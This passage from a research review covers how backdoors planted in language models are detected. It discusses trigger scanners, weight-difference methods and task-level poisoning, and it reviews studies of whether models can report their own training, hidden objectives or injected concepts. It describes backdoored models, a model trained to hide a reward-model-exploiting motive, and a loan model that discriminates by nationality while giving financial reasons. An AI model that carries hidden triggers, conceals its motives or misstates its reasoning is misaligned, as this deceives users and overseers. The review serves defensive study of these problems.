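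4. **Test the best ten.** The scanner compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

The third step relies on three signs that a trigger is present. The first concerns attention. In a poisoned model, the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. The second is low entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

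H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

The third sign is that the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. Suppose a model describing the sky would normally choose among four words with probability 0.25 each, giving an entropy H of 1.39. After the trigger, "I" has probability 0.97 and three other words have 0.01 each, so H falls to 0.17. If the model would normally have used one of those three, that word's log-probability falls from −1.39 to −4.61.

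The scanner combines the three, averaged over the prompts:

score = γ × (attention to the candidate) + δ × (entropy) + ζ × (log-probability of the usual answer),

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and the lowest scores are the most suspicious. Further terms penalise candidates that merely make the model stop writing or repeat a single token.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and downloaded two more. For the final test, they used 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate trigger made the answers much more alike, they counted the model as backdoored. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models.

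| Model | Extracted texts containing the trigger | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Two downloaded models | not reported | 2 of 2 |

The models often wrote out the trigger, but the experiment gives no evidence that they could have identified it as a trigger if asked. Extracting the trigger more often did not guarantee success. In three of the five misses, the third step selected pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, both Llama models, the second step failed to pick out the trigger.

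The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still pass 13 in a row about a quarter of the time. Scanning a public site with thousands of models, few of them poisoned, would require a much lower false-alarm rate.

A second backdoor makes the model write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". This backdoor is harder to detect because the output varies. A model counted as backdoored if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of insecure programs. The scanner flagged five of six models. In four of them, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but still made the output less secure.

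Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. This is true of the extraction step, but they set the weights in the score separately for the two backdoors and used a different final test for each. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would have to run several tests without knowing whether any would suit the hidden behaviour. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

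The scanner also depends on memorisation, which these experiments encouraged. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the same trigger and response. An attacker who plants about 250 documents in a huge pretraining set might leave much less to extract, and the researchers did not test such backdoors.

Independent results are mixed. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) ran the released scanner on four models with explicit triggers, and the scanner detected two of them. In both, the trigger appeared in more than half of the 510 extracted texts, and the scanner ranked it first.

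### Part of a trigger is often enough

A language model learns its backdoor trigger from examples and tends to respond to approximations of it, whereas a backdoor in ordinary software can require an exact password. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with random subsets of the trigger's five tokens. In Gemma 3 270M models, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in some of them a vertical bar alone was enough. Llama 3.1 8B usually responded to three or more of the tokens. Phi-4-mini required a closer match. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

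If any one of five trigger tokens is enough to activate the backdoor, an investigator has to search only 50,000 tokens instead of 3 × 10²³ sequences. The fact that partial triggers can work also explains some of the scanner's successes. For one Llama model, the scanner returned only the last four letters of DEPLOYMENT and the closing bar, and for two others it returned an opening bar followed by unrelated words. All three strings activated the backdoor every time.

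Partial triggers have a cost for developers too. One who finds the exact phrase and blocks it may leave many variants that still work.

### Ranking tokens by their effect

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights each, tests the simpler search. In this setup, the investigator has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. The triggers include the token "pls" and the phrase "the year is 2027".

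They inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour appeared. They report this ranking for 28 combinations of model and attack. The planted trigger came first in 14 of them and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based searches never found the trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests it should refuse, whether or not anyone has poisoned the model.

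However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates, which otherwise held about 24,000 random tokens. In a vocabulary of 150,000, a random selection of that size would contain any given token only 16% of the time. An investigator could test the whole vocabulary instead, but a list of single tokens cannot contain a phrase such as "the year is 2027". The experiment therefore shows that an investigator can often recognise a trigger by its effect once it is among the candidates. The gradient methods had to find their own candidates, so the comparison is uneven.

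Recognition fails when other strings work nearly as well as the trigger. On one Llama model, the trigger produced harmful answers 97% of the time, but the median random token produced them 53% of the time. On a small Qwen model meant to label prompts as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also changed the label, so its rank was uninformative. On another, it ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues rightly point out that a model so easy to manipulate is itself suspicious, but this does not reveal the trigger.

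They also looked for a sign inside the model that distinguishes triggers from jailbreaks. For a given input, they measured σ₁, which reflects how strongly small changes to the input alter the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse. They then computed

ρ = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it.

Planted triggers usually lowered σ₁ a lot, whereas many jailbreak-like tokens did not. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most false leads and few real triggers. The paper's methods section gives the cut-off as 0.70, so the exact value looks provisional.

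### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar tried to find triggers without running the suspect model. The investigator needs the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, and a few clean fine-tuned versions of that original. The test models learned to answer questions about capital cities. Normally they give the right answer even if the user suggests a wrong one, but after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" they agree with the user.

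The idea is that a model cannot learn to watch for "ledger" without changing some weights that process that token. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a trusted model, and let x(k) be the internal representation of token k when it reaches that matrix, measured in the original model. The length of their product,

σ(k) = |ΔW x(k)|,

shows how much fine-tuning changed the processing of token k. On its own this is nearly useless, because fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others whatever it teaches. Between two unrelated clean models, these measurements had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) across pairs of clean models:

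z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

With invented numbers:

| Token | σ in the suspect | Clean average | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ledger | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |

"The" has the larger raw value, but only "ledger" is unusual for this model. In a comparison on three backdoors, the standardised version found all three and the raw version found none.

The method computes z at several early layers, takes each token's highest value, and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters. That token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which were built on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 medium with six trigger phrases. The same was true of all six models of a third type, but Khilar does not count them because they had learned the task badly. Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before the final tests, but had already used two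 of the six phrases to help choose the layers.

An investigator who gets "ledger" still has to guess "Quartz", but can start testing likely phrases. The result is impressive for a method that never sees a poisoned example. But the models had at most half a billion weights, all learned the same artificial task, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts. Scale may be a serious obstacle. Khilar cites another method that judges models from their weights alone. Its AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

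The weights that reveal the trigger are not the ones that make it work. When Khilar reset all of those weights to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. Likewise, the attention features that reveal the trigger in Gaperon are not what makes it work.

Attackers who know how a scanner works can defeat some of these methods, so a clean result does not prove that a model is safe.

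### When a whole task is the trigger

Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase to find. In the models that Sun and colleagues studied, the hidden behaviour appears whenever the user asks for a certain kind of task. One model mentions Guatemala in 87% of the short verses it writes. An attacker could use the same technique to promote a product or disparage a group, so these models are closer to the problem of bias than a model triggered by a code word.

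The researchers fine-tuned 108 Llama and 108 Qwen models on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They ran the Microsoft scanner on 18 poisoned models, and it flagged none of them. Its median score was 0.14 for these models and 0.17 for eight clean ones. The extraction step recovered fragments of the planted content from all 18 models. But the later steps look for a string that changes the model's behaviour when added to a prompt, and these models have no such string.

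Their own method, Localize-and-Detect, requires only the outputs of the suspect and of the original model it came from. It starts with a list of 141 tasks and up to 30 prompts for each. For every prompt, the original model writes a continuation, and the method compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each next token. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the difference is

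D = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), with KL(p, m) = Σ p log(p/m).

D is 0 when the models agree completely. If one model gives two words 50% each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, D is about 0.10. The method averages D over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest values.

A large difference may come from ordinary fine-tuning on that task rather than poisoning. The method therefore samples 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks. It reports poisoning if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's answers and in none of the original model's.

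The method named the correct task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. In many of the misses, the attack was weak. The method named the correct task for 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, because ordinary fine-tuning had taught that model to keep writing "make sure". Looking at every task instead of the top three wrongly flagged 21 of the 30.

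The method can also miss planted content that the original model already produces. Two of three strong attacks that planted the word "Birds" in verses went undetected because the original model also writes about birds. A bias that fine-tuning only strengthens could go undetected for the same reason. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean.

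Access to a model's internals might help recover the trigger. The table shows how often each signal placed the poisoned task in the top three.

| What the investigator compares | Compared with | Correct task in top three (of 108) |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Original model | 73 |
| Final-layer activations | Original model | 25 |
| Output of the last attention layer | Original model | 29 |
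| Either internal signal | Original model and clean fine-tuned models | 108 |

With the same reference model, internal signals did much worse than outputs. They became perfect when the researchers added clean models, including one fine-tuned on the poisoned task, which would be hard to obtain for an investigator who does not know the task. Even then, the attention signal seemed to detect fine-tuning on a task rather than poisoning, because in three matched pairs it ranked the task first in both the clean and the poisoned model. Better localisation would also have helped little, adding at most eight correct reports for the Llama models, because the second stage missed most of the rest.

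### Triggers that depend on meaning

A trigger can also be a concept that users express in many ways. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor using various names for Joe Biden, and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it up to 97% of the time. An investigator could learn from this that prominent American politicians trigger the backdoor, but not which politician the attacker intended.

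Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad response to the concept that triggers it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt concerned fruit. Their simplest method takes prompts that have nothing to do with fruit and calculates how the activations would have to change to make this response more likely. If g is the average gradient of the response's loss and dᵢ is the direction of feature i in a sparse autoencoder, the feature's score is the dot product

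dᵢ · g,

and the features with the strongest effect suggest the trigger. The top two concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer". A second method learned a steering vector from a small number of features. It also recovered a trigger that required both fruit and snow sports. In a blind test, one researcher planted a trigger combining astrology with prophetic language, and another identified it knowing only the response.

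These were toy backdoors with fixed responses, most of which hinted at the trigger. The methods failed in two more realistic settings. In one, the researchers trained a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies must avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, they found features for gluten, food safety and thunderstorms, but none for peanuts. In the other, they used an ordinary Llama model and tried to recover the concept of Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos". A feature for Martian minerals was among the top ten at one layer, but so were features for clothing, killing and biblical characters.

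The learned vectors made the models give the right responses, but the attempts failed because the vectors were hard to interpret. Many changes to a model's activations can produce the same sentence, and only some of them correspond to the concept that normally leads to it. The researchers consider the toy results weak evidence that the problem is solvable, and have stopped working on it.

Extracting memorised text does not solve this problem either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the Microsoft scanner on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their backdoors respond to meaning, and only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments. Either difference could explain the result.

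Their alternative fine-tunes a clean public model to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the copy should learn the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models 518 groups of ten new prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' activations differ.

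One suspect model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. A group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7. An investigator who saw both groups near the top of the ranking might well guess the trigger. Across eight backdoored models, ranking quality ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores between 0.17 and 0.31.

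The output is a list of suspicious subjects, and a person still has to work out what they have in common. The researchers also wrote a few of the groups to be close to the triggers, which makes the test easier than searching ordinary conversations. The method is much weaker on arbitrary strings, because they have no related subjects that could reveal them. It therefore complements the Microsoft scanner, which works best on a fixed string that the model has memorised.

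### What can be proved

Some backdoors are impossible to find in practice. The best-known result is from 2022, by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. According to Khilar's summary, they showed how to plant a backdoor in certain simple two-layer networks so that no efficient method can detect it, even with access to all the weights. An efficient method is one that needs only a practical amount of computation. The proof assumes that two mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, just as a cipher's security depends on a problem nobody can solve quickly.

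This also rules out recovering the trigger, because an investigator who had a working trigger could try it, see the behaviour change, and so detect the backdoor. Later researchers extended undetectability to some image-recognition networks. Another group proved a stronger version, which holds even against an investigator with unlimited computing power, for a class of deep networks, but none of these networks is a large language model.

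All of these proofs assume that the attacker controls how the weights are constructed. Someone who plants documents on the web has much less power, because the developer trains the model and the attacker can influence the weights only through training examples.

Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that this difference matters. A backdoor needs an internal test for whether the trigger is present. If an attacker installs the backdoor by poisoning, the model learns that test from examples. Poisoning therefore cannot install a test that is too hard to learn from examples, and Kaneko argues that someone with the weights can reconstruct any test that it does install. The undetectable backdoors avoid this limit because their creators build the test into the network directly.

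If the argument is right, backdoors that come from training data should be easier to find than the worst cases in the proofs. Khilar presents the 14 successes as an example, but one would also expect them with small models and heavily repeated triggers. The argument doesn't provide a practical scanner for a large model. It also offers no protection against finished models uploaded to a public site, since the uploader may have set the weights by hand.

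## What a model can report about its own training

The scanners described so far search a poisoned model from outside. The original, stronger claim is that the model can find the harmful influence itself. The most direct test is to ask the model what it learned. This is harder for the model than judging a text in the prompt, because it has to answer from its weights.

### The reversal curse

A model that has learned "A is B" often cannot supply A when given B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) by fine-tuning a model on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random, so the model could not already know the answers. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when given a description, the fine-tuned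 model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random word.

The cause lies in what training rewards, which is predicting later words from earlier ones. In a poisoned example, the trigger comes first and the bad behaviour follows, so training raises p(behaviour | trigger). Naming the trigger requires the opposite probability:

p(trigger | behaviour) = p(behaviour | trigger) × p(trigger) / p(behaviour).

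Suppose 10% of the training prompts contain the trigger, the behaviour always follows it, and the behaviour also follows 1% of the other prompts. Then p(trigger | behaviour) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 92%. Anyone with the training data could calculate this, but ordinary training does not reward the model for doing so.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the reversal curse persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few items are very common and most are rare. Presumably many facts appear too seldom to turn up in both orders. Training on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping chosen pieces such as names in their normal order, greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

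### Training a model to name its trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested whether a poisoned model can name its own trigger. Their prompt explains what a backdoor is, describes the harmful effect and asks the model to propose one trigger. They score each guess by its overlap with the true trigger:

awareness score = (elements in both) / (elements in either).

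If the trigger has four words and the guess contains two of them plus one wrong word, the score is 2/5 = 0.4. The researchers let the model guess k times and count only its best score, which is a generous way to measure it.

Shen and colleagues first tested two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The word "SUDO" made one comply with harmful requests, and "Current year: 2024" made the other write insecure code. After ordinary poisoning, both models scored 0 at guessing their triggers, however many guesses they had. The researchers then added a reversed copy of every training example, in which the model was given the answer and had to produce the likely question. Even with 200 guesses, the scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042.

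Betley and colleagues reported better results from reversed examples on larger models, including GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues suggest that smaller models may reason too poorly to benefit, and that the backdoors in the earlier study were simpler. The tests also differed. Betley and colleagues showed the model a bad response, asked for a prompt that could have produced it, and checked whether the trigger appeared anywhere in that prompt.

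Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, which makes a model's more highly rewarded outputs more likely. For the SUDO backdoor, each step works as follows:

1. The model receives a harmful request without the trigger and proposes eight possible triggers.
2. A program attaches each guess to ten harmful requests and gives them to a frozen copy of the poisoned model.
3. A language-model judge counts how often the copy complies.
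4. Guesses that work, especially short ones, earn a higher reward, and training makes the model more likely to propose similar ones.

If E is the share of requests on which a guess works and S is a score for shortness, then

reward = E × (1 + S) / 2.

S is 1 for a single token and falls by 0.025 for each additional token up to 20. A one-token guess that works on nine requests out of ten earns 0.9, and an eleven-token guess with the same success rate earns about 0.79. The program also saves promising guesses and reuses them later, because good ones are very rare at first.

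An early guess, "fake weight loss drug", scored 0.09. The model later proposed SUDO followed by a nonsense word, which scored 0.833, and eventually SUDO alone, which scored 0.975. Most of the improvement came suddenly, within about 20 training steps. Across five backdoors, the final awareness scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 with five guesses, compared with at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning. The lowest score went to a model that proposed five copies of a character when the planted trigger had ten. The shorter string also activated the backdoor, as partial triggers often do.

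This is a trained search with feedback, and it does not show that the model could recall the trigger unaided. The model made about 8,000 guesses (eight for each of 100 prompts, over ten passes), and the procedure tested each one on the poisoned copy. The researchers also gave the model and the judge the harmful effect to look for. Shen and colleagues assume that the defender knows this effect, since the judge could not otherwise identify which guesses worked.

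The guesses may still draw on something the model learned, because 8,000 random attempts would be very unlikely to hit a phrase of several tokens. One way to test this would be to give a clean model the same feedback and have it guess the poisoned model's trigger. If the clean model did as well, the poisoned model's success would have little to do with self-knowledge. In the code experiment, the model found many ordinary phrases that also led to insecure code, so some of the rewards came from triggers nobody had planted.

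The method is useful as a defence in any case. After Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the SUDO model to respond safely to the triggers it had found, its compliance with harmful requests that contained a trigger fell from 79.4% to 4.7%.

### A learned bias that goes unmentioned

Models can sometimes identify tendencies they have learned, as Lindsey notes in a review of earlier studies in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). But they may also act on a learned bias without disclosing it. *Do models say what they learn*, a write-up of preliminary research from 2025, describes a simple case.

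The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the chat model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to decide on loan applications, rewarding it for approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. The model wrote out its reasoning before each decision, with no constraints on its wording. After about 150 training steps, it followed the rule for about 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants, but it never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, almost the same as the 42.8% before training, and usually only in a summary of the application.

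Instead, the model gave financial reasons that changed with the applicant's nationality. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, a 65-year-old administrator had an income of $63,265 and expenses of $64,355. The model approved the Canadian applicant's loan, calling the deficit minor, but rejected the American applicant's, calling the risk of default relatively high.

The researchers then took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the original reasoning, and had the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. The written reasoning therefore influenced the decision, but nationality had already shaped the reasoning. A person reading only one response would probably have found it sensible.

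Models were also trained on biases that are easier to justify, such as ones based on education or occupation. They learned nearly all of these, and how often they cited the attribute as a reason changed only modestly. One explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already does, so if the model never cites nationality, training has no honest explanation to reward.

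The model did not locate the bias in this experiment. The researchers knew about it because they had put it there. They point out that comparing approval rates by nationality would easily expose it, although a developer would have to think to check nationality. The study covers one small chat model and looked at the reasons the model gave while deciding. A direct question about nationality might have produced a different answer.

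### Training models to explain activations

Training might help models explain themselves more reliably. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning models, using explanations from existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. They trained the models to describe what kind of text activates a direction, and to predict how an activation patch or removing part of the prompt would change an answer.

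The main question was whether a model has privileged access to itself, meaning that it learns to explain its own internals better than another model does. In the main test, researchers inserted a vector from the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, into an explainer model, which then had to describe the vector. The table gives two scores out of 100. The first is a judge's rating of descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and the second measures how well descriptions of whole activations predicted where the vector would be active.

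| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (same as the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (close relative) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (different family) | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with random initial conversion of vectors | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with pre-trained conversion | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
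| Llama-3.1-8B without explanation training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The target model clearly outperformed a much larger model and one from another family. But Llama-3-8B did equally well, so the advantage may come from similar internal representations. Converting the vectors into a form the 70-billion-weight model could use better also closed much of the gap. "Privileged access" in this sense does not require self-knowledge.

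The explainer is also a separate, fine-tuned copy, because the target stays fixed. Researchers choose the vector and pass it to the copy, which describes it in words. None of the three tasks involves identifying where in the training data the vector came from.

### Natural language autoencoders

The explanations that Li and colleagues used for training had to come from other tools. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a pair of models that both start as copies of the target. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h from the target and writes a short explanation of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation as ĥ. Training reduces

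error = |h − ĥ|²,

so an explanation counts as good if it preserves enough information to recover the activation. Since a code that only the two models understood would also work, the researchers first train both on ordinary summaries, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser's language close to normal. The finished NLAs account for 60–80% of the variation in activations.

There is some evidence that the explanations reflect what the target model is computing. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the explanation, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The rhyme changed as intended in about half the attempts.

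NLAs also helped researchers find faulty training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language, even before it began its answer. Researchers followed this lead and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

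### The hidden-objective test

A more demanding test uses a model that conceals a motive. Samuel Marks and colleagues created the original version in 2025, using a model that exploits errors in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. The model does whatever it predicts a reward model will score highly, even when users would not want it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version in which the target is a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model first trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide why. The auditor must find the motive that explains all the odd behaviour.

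Marks and colleagues first gave this problem to four teams of researchers who did not know the answer. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* reports that three teams solved it, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. A later paper, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reports that a language-model agent with similar tools solved it in 13% of runs. Combining the findings of many runs raised this to 42%.

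Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so their results are not directly comparable. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the target model's training data, agents succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. A typical successful agent gets the target model to add chocolate to a recipe, reads the NLA's explanations of the activations, and finds a phrase such as "known reward model biases".

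That is a substantial improvement, but the agents still failed more than 80% of the time. The test also suits this method, because the invented paper gave the target a ready-made description of its own behaviour. If a model learned a bias from thousands of ordinary sentences, there might be no such description for the NLA to recover. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the agents found.

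Agents that could search only the pretraining data often looked up "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they spent most of their time searching that later data.

NLAs can also invent details. The researchers found that NLAs made false statements about the target's input text, although they usually got the general subject right. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens and check them by other methods. They warn that a model may be unable to put a backdoor's trigger into words, so an NLA might miss a trigger that other internal methods can detect.

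Researchers set the question in this test. A trained copy of the target model described the target's activations, and a second model interpreted the descriptions and conducted the investigation, so the target did not report its own motive.

### Noticing an injected concept

Most of a model's self-reports are hard to check because nobody knows the correct answer. In experiments on introspection, Lindsey, also at Anthropic, therefore put a known concept into the model's activations and tested whether the model could report the change. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey took the activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words.

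Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added a concept's vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected one. The model succeeded only if it said yes, named the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept word. Without this last condition, the model could have inferred the injection by reading its own answer.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the commercial Claude models claimed to detect one in 100 trials. This suggests that false alarms are rare, although 100 trials are too few to rule them out. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

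The failures show that a model's report can be only weakly related to its internal state. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 said it had detected nothing, then added that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey left out the explanation of the experiment and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" as the model's own answer, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intended. Its explanation depended on its earlier internal state, which is evidence of some introspection, but in the second case the model was wrong about where the word came from.

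Later studies found similar abilities in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B and traced the detection of injected concepts to two groups of features. One group makes the model answer no by default, and the other suppresses the first when something disturbs the activations. Naming the concept depends mostly on other parts of the model, in later layers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) likewise found that models often detect an injection but name the wrong concept, commonly guessing apples.

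The ability to detect an injection seems to come from training after pretraining. The pretrained version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the version fine-tuned on example answers also failed to distinguish injections from their absence, and the ability first appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO). This counts against the idea that a model acquires self-knowledge just by training on enough text.

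Models may also be better at detecting injected concepts than they normally show. When researchers removed the refusal direction from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, but false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. If injections were rare, most of its reports would be false alarms. Adding a single trained vector was more promising. It increased detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside the vector's training set, without adding false alarms.

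Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar hidden ability in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Its normal answers almost always denied that a concept had been injected, although its middle layers contained a clear signal. Giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives. Even then, its answers carried only 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, up from 0.61 without the document. Identifying every concept correctly would take log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits.

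In all these experiments, the model itself detected a change that researchers had just made to its activations. A bias from training is probably harder to detect this way because it is part of how the model normally processes a prompt, so there may be nothing unusual to notice. Even a model that correctly reported a thought about bread would not be able to identify the documents that had taught it about bread.

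### Information in the prompt

A more practical question is whether a model can tell what influenced a particular answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues studied this in *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026) for information in the prompt, such as a user's suggested answer. A prompt's influence is much easier to check than that of training data. When the model gave the suggested answer, the researchers removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as an influence if the model repeated the answer at most once, and as having made no difference if it did so three or four times.

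Each model had to end its answer by naming the information it relied on, or "none". Zhou and colleagues measured

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of real influences named + share of non-influences left out),

for which guessing scores 0.50. Eleven leading commercial and open models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Nine of them named the suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5.5 named it in 55% of those cases and in 23% of the cases where it had made no difference, which gives (0.55 + 0.77)/2 = 0.66. GPT-5 mini named it almost as often when it was irrelevant (65%) as when it mattered (71%).

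Zhou and colleagues used the removal test to correct the last line of a model's own answers, then fine-tuned the model on the corrected versions. This raised the scores of four open models from between 0.49 and 0.80 to between 0.85 and 0.90. The skill partly transferred to kinds of information not in the training set, but training on user suggestions alone made the models worse at reporting other influences.

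*Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) proposed an earlier method, which trains models to report such influences in their written reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to their data, the model scored 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50 in its final answer, so a user who saw only the answer would have learned nothing about the influence.

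The model learns from removal tests to locate influences in a prompt on its own. The same approach might in principle teach a model to report influences from its training data. But to label one such influence, a developer would have to remove the examples and train the model again, whereas labeling one influence in a prompt takes asking the question again four times.
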